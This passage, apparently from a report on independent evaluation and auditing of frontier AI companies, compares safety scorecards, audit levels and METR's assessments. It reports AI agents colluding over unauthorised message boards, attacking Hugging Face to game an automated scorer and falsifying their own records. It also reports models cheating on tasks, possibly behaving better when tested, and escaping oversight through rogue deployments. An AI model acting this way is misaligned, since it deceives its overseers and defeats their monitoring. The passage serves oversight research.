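The choice to weight all domains equally could affect the ranking. To check, the calculation below converts each domain grade to its number on the American grade scale (B is 3.0, B- is 2.7, C+ is 2.3, down to 0 for F) and counts one domain twice. Anthropic's six grades add up to 15.3. Counting its D+ for existential safety a second time adds 1.3, and dividing the total by seven gives 2.37.

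| Company | Published score | Letters with equal weights | Existential safety doubled | Current harms doubled | Risk assessment doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.37 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.13 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.81 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
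| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The order holds almost everywhere. Alibaba Cloud overtakes Z.ai, but it does so with equal weights too, because the institute rounds scores down to the nearest letter and the two companies were only 0.01 apart. Rounding also causes the tie between Z.ai and xAI in the last column. Combining the more exact published overall scores with the range of scores each letter could stand for gives a firmer answer. Assuming the institute rounds domain scores as it rounds overall ones, doubling the weight of any one of the six domains leaves every company in its place, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud may swap.

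Larger changes in the weights can alter the ranking. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both did better than Meta on current harms, and Alibaba Cloud would pass Meta overall if that domain counted somewhat more than three times as much as each of the others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still be the top three. A reader can therefore safely conclude that the panel judged those three to be well ahead of the rest, but can't conclude anything from the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

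This exercise tests only the weights. Reweighting would not reveal whether the reviewers were too harsh on a company in every domain, or whether a company's silence lowered all six of its grades.

### Grading disclosure alone

Researchers at Stanford and other universities avoid some of these judgements by scoring companies only on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 companies and their flagship foundation models, which are large models that can serve many purposes. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and the pay of data workers. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and how the company tested them, and 36 concern its use and effects after release.

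IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. They published many test results but often too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell how much a good result is due to test questions that were in the training data.

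The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025, partly because the index itself changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter, added new ones, and scored four companies for the first time. All four did badly. Without them the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. Some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

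A high score on this index is not evidence that a company is safe. Companies earn the point on risk thresholds by disclosing them, so a reckless threshold can earn the same point as a cautious one. IBM, the most transparent company on the index, was also one of the Seoul signatories that METR listed as having no frontier safety policy at the end of 2025. Transparency and safety conflict most clearly over open weights. A company earns a point by letting anyone download its model, but it then has little control over users who retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, scores companies on preventing this kind of retraining.

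The narrow question makes a low score on this index easier to interpret. It means that the company disclosed little, whereas a low grade on the AI Safety Index can mean either that the company does little about safety or that it publishes little about what it does.

### Objections to grading from outside

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, also runs a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation and promotes a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until scientists agree that it is safe. Three of the index's indicators cover endorsement of that statement, participation in the institute's own survey, and companies' positions on AI safety laws. A company that opposes a bill may therefore lose marks even if it has good reasons.

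The institute replies that independent experts assign all the grades and that it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. This answers only part of the objection, because the institute still chose the experts, the indicators and the evidence. A stronger point in its favor is that removing the entire information sharing domain, which contains all three indicators, leaves the ranking unchanged apart from the near-tie between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai also got a D in that domain even though its chief executive signed the statement.

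The Stanford index also had a possible conflict of interest, because Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. The team disclosed this and reported that it had finalised the scores before he started.

**The grades may favor companies that publish more, because reviewers have more to credit.** The earlier study of twelve safety frameworks had the same problem. The institute tries to counter this by grading risk assessment on tests that companies have run, and current harms on benchmark results and real incidents. The rankings do differ there. For example, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta on current harms, although Meta has a published safety framework and they have none.

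Some newer scorecards test the models directly instead of reviewing company documents. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get past refusals. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that another tracker found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models faring worst. A company can't improve such results by writing a better policy. But a refusal test doesn't measure whistleblower protection or what a company does with a model before release, so it can only supplement the other scorecards.

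**The reviewers disagreed in at least one domain.** Some found too little evidence to judge the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C means that every reviewer chose C or that half chose A and half chose F. Confidentiality may help reviewers to be frank, but the institute could publish the spread of grades without names. It acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements and that letting them set the weights makes the grades less consistent.

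Companies score lower when they disclose little, and the institute concedes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. This can produce odd results. Alibaba Cloud got a D- for governance and Z.ai an F, even though reviewers cited documented retaliation against a whistleblower at Alibaba Cloud and no such incident at Z.ai. Chinese companies may also have less reason to publish voluntary promises, because they respond to government standards and even to draft rules. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of those rules so that they would not judge Chinese companies purely by Western norms.

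Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral is known for models that anyone can download and modify, and some of the indicators fit such models badly. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" and got no answer to the survey. Mistral's objection is less persuasive because it was also in the bottom group on the Stanford index, which gives credit for openness.

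If companies could withhold information without hurting their scores, those with bad results would do best to hide them. Marking a practice as "not disclosed", separately from "poor", would keep some pressure on companies to disclose without implying that reviewers had seen evidence of bad conduct.

### Whether companies change after a bad grade

The best evidence that scorecards prompt companies to disclose more comes from the Stanford index. In 2024 the team asked companies to submit reports on their practices, and every company it had also scored in 2023 published something new. Companies disclosed new information for an average of 16.6 indicators, and Wan and colleagues report that some set up internal processes to prepare for the index. New disclosures earned AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer about half of their points. Companies probably would not have published these facts then if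 nobody had asked.

The effect has since weakened. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the team contacted them fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral both prepared reports in 2024, but the team had to compile theirs in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure now depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide pressure.

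There is less evidence that the AI Safety Index changes companies' behavior. In response to its survey, companies have disclosed facts they had not published, such as details of whistleblower policies at Meta and Google DeepMind. Meta's improvement is consistent with bad grades having an effect, but Meta had also changed its leadership, and legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching. Four leading companies weakened their pause pledges even though the Future of Life Institute was grading them regularly. The institute gives each company a list of ways to raise its score "with relatively modest effort", and Anthropic's list begins with restoring its pause commitment. Promising to stop while competitors continue is harder than publishing a whistleblower policy.

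Wan and colleagues noticed that the five Frontier Model Forum members they scored all ranked in the exact middle. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. If so, scorecards can help maintain a minimum level of disclosure among companies that care about the embarrassment. They have less influence on the others. For example, xAI and Mistral were in the bottom group on the Stanford index, and neither answered the institute's survey a few months later.

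## Evaluations and audits that use non-public information

An assessor who reads internal records and questions staff can often tell poor practice from poor disclosure, which scorecards can't do. However, the company decides whether to let the assessor in, and the terms they negotiate affect what the assessor can find and how much of it the public can read.

### Six steps, and how each can fail

The company and the assessor first agree on a scope, and the company provides access. The assessor tests models or inspects records. The company then checks the draft for factual errors and secrets. The assessor publishes the result, and somebody follows up.

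An accurate report can mislead if its scope is badly chosen. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "abstraction error" for cases where an assessor examines one part of a company properly and readers treat the result as a verdict on the whole. For example, an assessor might find that a company's main chatbot is well controlled but never learn about an internal version with broader permissions. A company may also protect its public product well but leave the servers that store its model weights exposed.

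Assessors may have too little access. With black-box access, they can only send prompts and read the answers, while gray-box access gives them some of the internal access that white-box access provides. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Even an assessor with deep access may receive only records that favor the company, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends random samples of logs and protected channels for whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. Companies that worry about leaks can have assessors work on their premises or on monitored laptops.

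The assessor can rerun some of the company's own tests, attack its safeguards and compare what staff say with the records of their decisions. They should also confirm that the model they received is the one the company uses. The company should not be able to watch the tests, or it may prepare its next model for them.

A company's check of a draft review can improve it. While METR was reviewing one of Anthropic's reports, Anthropic supplied details that led METR to downgrade or drop some of its criticisms. But the check also gives the company a chance to press for softer wording, and in early 2026 Anthropic could veto METR's reviews. METR wants to limit this right to redactions. It also publishes two versions of a review, one of the report it first received and one of the report after the company's corrections, so readers can see what the criticism changed.

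When the assessor doesn't publish its findings, the public may have only the company's summary. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that external testing by METR "was consistent with" Anthropic's conclusion about automated AI research. A reader can't tell from that sentence alone how long METR tested the model or what result would have been inconsistent.

Even a good report goes out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends examining a company's governance once or twice a year, reviewing training runs, releases and incidents as they occur, and automatically monitoring anything that changes daily. A conclusion should lapse when the conditions behind it change. In May 2026, for instance, METR published a review that covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. The review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic already had.

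### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicating how much confidence an audit can justify. Its cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | The system's dangerous abilities and basic safeguards, and decisions about it | Most of what the company states |
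| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; about $1 million or more | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of logs; full safety cases; incident records; staff in several departments | Whether the company's test results hold up and staff follow its policies | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; relevant internal messages; any process or decision | Major training runs, releases and safety exceptions as they happen | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
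| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, computing hardware and unannounced inspections | Whether the company is hiding models, computing power or activities | Nothing about the company's honesty, only that no unknown technique defeats the checks |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which might be defined as those that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art.

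The paper counts METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report among the earliest AAL-1 audits, though it acknowledges that some other professions would not call such a limited exercise an audit. An AAL-1 auditor can find glaring problems but is unlikely to notice if staff are ignoring a written policy. An AAL-2 auditor can detect negligence and selective reporting but could miss sophisticated fraud.

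Suppose a company claims that no internal model exceeded its authority last quarter, and the auditor finds nothing wrong. That finding would support quite different conclusions at each of the four levels.

| Level | What the auditor could conclude | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The company has rules for its agents, staff report no breach, and the one system under test kept to its permissions | Another model broke the rules, or staff missed or concealed a breach |
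| AAL-2 | Samples of logs from the main internal systems contain no breach, and staff handled the sampled alerts as the policy requires | The breach was outside the samples, or in a system that the company did not disclose |
| AAL-3 | Monitoring of all known internal models found no breach, and the computing records leave no room for a large hidden operation | The monitors missed a breach, or somebody tampered with them |
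| AAL-4 | The auditors found no breach, and the company could not have hidden one by any known method | The company used an unknown method, or the auditors failed to recognise a breach |

At AAL-1, the auditor would mostly be repeating the company's claim. At AAL-2, the result depends on the sample. If the auditor checks 3,000 random runs and finds no breach, the 95% upper bound is about one breach per 1,000 runs, or about 1,000 breaches for a company with a million runs in the quarter. An AAL-3 auditor could conclude much more, but only if the monitoring was in place when the quarter began. At any level, the company must also have written down what each model was allowed to do, or nobody can tell what counts as a breach.

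*Frontier AI Auditing* considered AAL-1 achievable immediately, and AAL-2 achievable by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect secrets. It described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as not yet feasible. It said that large investments might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain.

Much of the missing technology concerns computing power. To rule out a hidden training run, auditors need to account for how a company used its chips, with records the company can't forge. At AAL-4, they might take some chips apart to look for tampering. Governments may want this much certainty before they rely on an agreement between the United States and China.

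The levels are mainly defined by how much the auditor has to trust the company. But in the Hugging Face attack, AI agents falsified parts of their own records. An honest company could therefore unknowingly give an auditor false logs, so auditors also need to ask whether the models could have altered the evidence.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In the simplest of METR's three kinds of assessment, a company writes its argument and METR checks it. For its first review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

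METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and asked more than two dozen questions. It agreed that publishing the passages would mostly have disadvantaged Anthropic without telling the public much about the risk.

Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR agreed, but found some of the supporting arguments weak. Its main objection was that the model might have behaved better in Anthropic's tests because it recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of misbehaviour that those tests had not detected. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which its predecessor did, although it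 had checked the two models differently.

METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This kind of evidence is not available before a release, so the same review done then would have supported the conclusion less strongly.

In its next review, METR found a problem that readers of the public report could not have seen. Anthropic had surveyed 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none believed it met the threshold. Five had initially given a less reassuring answer, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. According to METR (2026), one of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted that person as a no without a direct answer.

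METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also criticises the questionnaire. The most reassuring option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on months of public use. It judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this conclusion.

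These reviews were useful because METR assessed the conclusion separately from the argument for it, whereas a single grade would have combined the two. Anthropic revised the sabotage report in response, and METR then removed two significant criticisms and six minor ones. But such a review starts with the company's own account, so if Anthropic had left out an entire danger, METR might not have had the records to notice.

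### An assessment of four companies

In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report starts with METR's own questions about the risk, but companies could still refuse to take part. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) reports that it advised METR on negotiating the agreements behind the pilot.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used them. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. It considered separately whether the agents had the ability, whether they might try, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them.

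METR assessed the agents' ability using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of internal use. The agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

To assess whether agents might try, METR collected incidents from public reports, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR was not aware of any agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. It gave little weight to tests that researchers had designed to provoke misbehaviour.

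The companies' monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses in its monitoring and found some, though METR thought current models would have great difficulty exploiting them.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

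In an update for its donors, METR calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far. The design addresses one weakness of a review tied to a release, because METR can repeat the assessment at intervals and include models that are never released to the public.

The July attack, less than two months later, only partly fits METR's scenario. OpenAI had started the agents itself, but the agents then worked together for days on something nobody had authorised.

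### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to establish what those agents had done and why. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). These covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

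The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI says that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators did not examine either of these, and they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack.

During the investigators' first two days on site, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts. It had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could have missed agents with a different role. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the last visit it provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent behind each one. They estimated that they now had slightly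 over 90% of the activity on the board. This was a good check because it tested whether the evidence was complete without relying on OpenAI's assurance.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and were trying to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of an agent's actions. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out others that were harder to detect.

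The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also had far more text than they could read. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each of the 1,300 transcripts had contained one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

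The AI agents that did much of the investigators' reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these mistakes but expected that others remained. They also worried that GPT-5.6 Sol was too sympathetic to the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. A second team using a different model could have tested these concerns.

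OpenAI published its own report on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts it at 37 pages, compared with 91 for the independent report. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and did not check its claims, so the two reports cannot be assumed to confirm each other on every point.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, LessWrong's copy of the independent report, criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents. METR has also asked for more than it got. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*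 reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and wants experiments that remove parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

The commenter's criticism is fair for questions about OpenAI's responsibility, since the agreement excluded most of those questions. But it doesn't discredit the account of what the agents did, for which the investigators had strong evidence. The investigators also had only the access OpenAI chose to offer. METR admits it considered whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

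### When the company removes the best evidence

Redactions had little effect on METR's conclusions about Opus 4.6 and the Hugging Face attack. They mattered much more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), where METR could publish its main conclusions but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR had access to Anthropic's non-public information from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that this covered data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with great uncertainty.

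The estimate would have been lower without the non-public data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and METR explained that its figure was higher because it included unreleased models. METR also saw informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but it discounted these as very weak evidence.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make it harder for others to check METR's work, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

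His argument is plausible, but readers can't test it because the evidence is secret. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they have to take on trust. But researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden data. If a second assessor saw the same data and reached a similar estimate, the public would have more reason to believe the estimate, and Anthropic would not have to make any of its methods public.

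### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models before release. At the end of 2025, *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that participation in outside assessments was voluntary and that evaluators depended on companies' goodwill for access, as the UK institute had found after the Bletchley summit. CAISI can avoid this dependence when a model's weights are public, because anyone can then test the model without the developer's help.

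Some companies have given government institutes more than prompt access, including access to a model's written reasoning and internal documents. Gray-box and white-box access remained very limited at the end of 2025. The British institute and Anthropic have also tried a system that lets an evaluator run tests without either side revealing its secrets to the other, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

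Both bodies publish some of their work, mostly about models, such as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. The British institute's report on Claude Mythos 5 shows that a government tester can uncover an incident as well as measure a model's abilities. To check whether a company follows its own safety policy, a government would need records of the company's decisions and internal use of its models, and perhaps a law entitling it to them.

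*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that private auditors should do most of the auditing, under public supervision. Governments struggle to keep up with the industry and to recruit and keep enough specialists, and a body that both regulated and audited companies would hold a lot of power. But only a government can penalise a negligent auditor or accredit one with legal authority, and some threats can't be assessed without classified information. A government tester also doesn't risk losing a client.

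### Too few qualified assessors

An audit of a whole company requires experts in AI, cybersecurity, biology and corporate governance, and few organisations have them all. METR said it lacked the expertise to investigate how soon AI might automate dangerous research in biology or cybersecurity, and it did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February 2026 report. The amount of material to review is also growing. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August edition has 186 pages, almost all meaningfully new.

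All three kinds of assessment described here depended heavily on METR. Its work at Anthropic in August overlapped with the last visit to OpenAI. If METR makes a methodological mistake or has a dispute with a company, there may be nobody else ready to do the same work. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so it can't fund more staff with fees as demand grows.

Money is probably not the main obstacle for the industry as a whole. One AAL-1 audit a year for each of the twelve companies with a published safety policy would cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million in total, based on the estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Those estimates may be too low for audits that involve a lot of reading. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free, in six days. That amount is within the estimated range for an entire AAL-1 audit,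 and it doesn't include salaries.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that a lead auditor take responsibility for the result and bring in subcontractors for areas such as security or biology. It also recommends an accreditation programme with separate qualifications for each specialty. Accreditation could stop companies from hiring unqualified auditors who are likely to go easy on them. Strict entry requirements would keep the number of auditors small for years, while looser ones would let the field grow faster but risk audits by people who complete a checklist without understanding the system.

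## What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator can have the right expertise and still depend on the company it evaluates. METR, for example, takes no payment for its risk assessments, but in early 2026 Anthropic could veto its reviews. It helps to ask separately who selects the evaluator, who pays it, who controls its access, who edits its report, and who can punish it.

How independent an evaluator needs to be depends on the job. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) gives several uses for third-party assessments, including adding to a company's expertise and building confidence in its safety claims. A virologist who helps a company design a test can be its paid adviser, but someone who assures the public that the company's claims are true needs to be much more independent of it.

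### How honest people can produce a biased report

A company that chooses its evaluator can skew the published estimate of risk even when everyone involved is honest. Suppose five evaluators, who make different assumptions, would put the chance that a safeguard fails at 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. The company hires the one whose approach it finds most sensible, which happens to be the one with the 2% estimate. Readers then see an estimate that is a third of the 6% average. A company that can choose its evaluator can usually also choose not to hire one, and the Forum says its members use outside assessment "where appropriate".

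Payment affects an evaluator's smaller decisions, such as whether a strange transcript counts as deception, or whether a weakness belongs in the summary or in an appendix. Staff who hope to renew a contract may settle close calls in the client's favour without noticing. Donors can create the opposite pressure, since those who give because they fear a catastrophe may give more after an alarming report.

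Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that how much access an evaluator gets shapes its whole method. A company may have sincere reasons to limit that access. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a cautious security team at a company might still decide to show METR less. Whatever the reason, METR would then be able to check less.

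A company's corrections can bias a report even if every one of them is right. If a draft has five errors that are unfair to the company and five that favour it, the company's staff will probably object to the unfair ones and may not notice the others. The final report would then have half as many errors, but all of them would favour the company. Secrecy rules can have the same effect. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR used in that report. Staff who apply such a rule in good faith may still be stricter with embarrassing material.

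A company can punish an evaluator by suing it, ending its access or hiring someone else next time. Even if the company never does any of this, an evaluator who is 95% sure of one criticism and 70% sure of another may publish only the first because of the threat, and readers won't know about the second. The power to punish can improve reports if it belongs to somebody who wants accuracy, such as a regulator that can ban auditors for false findings.

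### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these powers comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happened when factories could no longer choose and pay their own pollution auditors.

Gujarat had required yearly audits of plants with high pollution potential since 1996. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could ban firms that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

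The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
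- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while re-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of their readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules reduced such false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

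Plants also polluted less once their auditors reported more accurately. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. This result is less solid than the one on false reports. The estimated drop shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The drop was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

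Because the researchers introduced the new rules as a package, they couldn't measure the effect of each part, but they did explain why the parts depend on each other. If a central fund pays auditors but plants still choose them, plants will look for a lenient one. Re-checks alone are a weak deterrent when a reputation for leniency wins clients, and random assignment alone fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

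### What carries over to AI

Psychologists cited by Duflo and colleagues had suggested that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The experiment gives more reason for hope, because the same audit firms behaved differently once their incentives changed. That should apply to AI as well, so a dispute over an evaluator's independence need not be an attack on anyone's character.

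Random assignment is harder to transfer to frontier AI. It was possible in Gujarat because 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Few organisations can assess a frontier developer, and choosing at random among two or three wouldn't change much. An evaluator also needs months to learn a company's systems, and would lose much of that knowledge if it had to switch companies every year.

Gujarat also had an agreed way to measure pollution. The limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment. By contrast, José Orallo of Cambridge University told Transformer in 2025 that "AI evaluation is in disarray". He later signed the open letter on embedded evaluators, so he evidently didn't think outsiders should stop trying. Two teams can disagree about the risk of a catastrophe without either making a false report, and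 paying a bonus for accuracy would require knowing which team was more accurate.

Some parts of an AI evaluation, such as how many of 1,000 security alerts the staff followed up or whether a monitor was running on a given day, resemble a pollution reading. A second team could re-check those, but it would have to check a larger share than the 20% re-checked in Gujarat. An auditor there who falsified ten readings had about an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that publishes two reports a year would have only a 36% chance of having at least one re-checked. Re-checking most reports, or sampling individual findings from each, would be better.

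The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. If nobody acts on an AI evaluator's findings, accurate reports may have little effect on what companies do.

### Financial auditing after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and losses. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from Enron. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a nonprofit body to decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. The Act also restricted what else an auditor can sell to a company it audits. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't require it.

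Later research suggests that the inspections helped. In 2011 the accounting researchers Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms had left the market after the Act, and that those firms had tended to do worse work than the ones that stayed. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The auditors that American inspectors could examine were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business than those they couldn't.

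Companies still choose and pay their financial auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform, in any sector, that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. So the evidence from finance supports outside inspection of auditors and restrictions on their other business, but it doesn't show how much more honest audits would be if companies couldn't choose their auditors. Strict rules would also do more harm in AI than in finance, which could lose 600 weak auditors because many others remained.

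### The evaluators' own conditions

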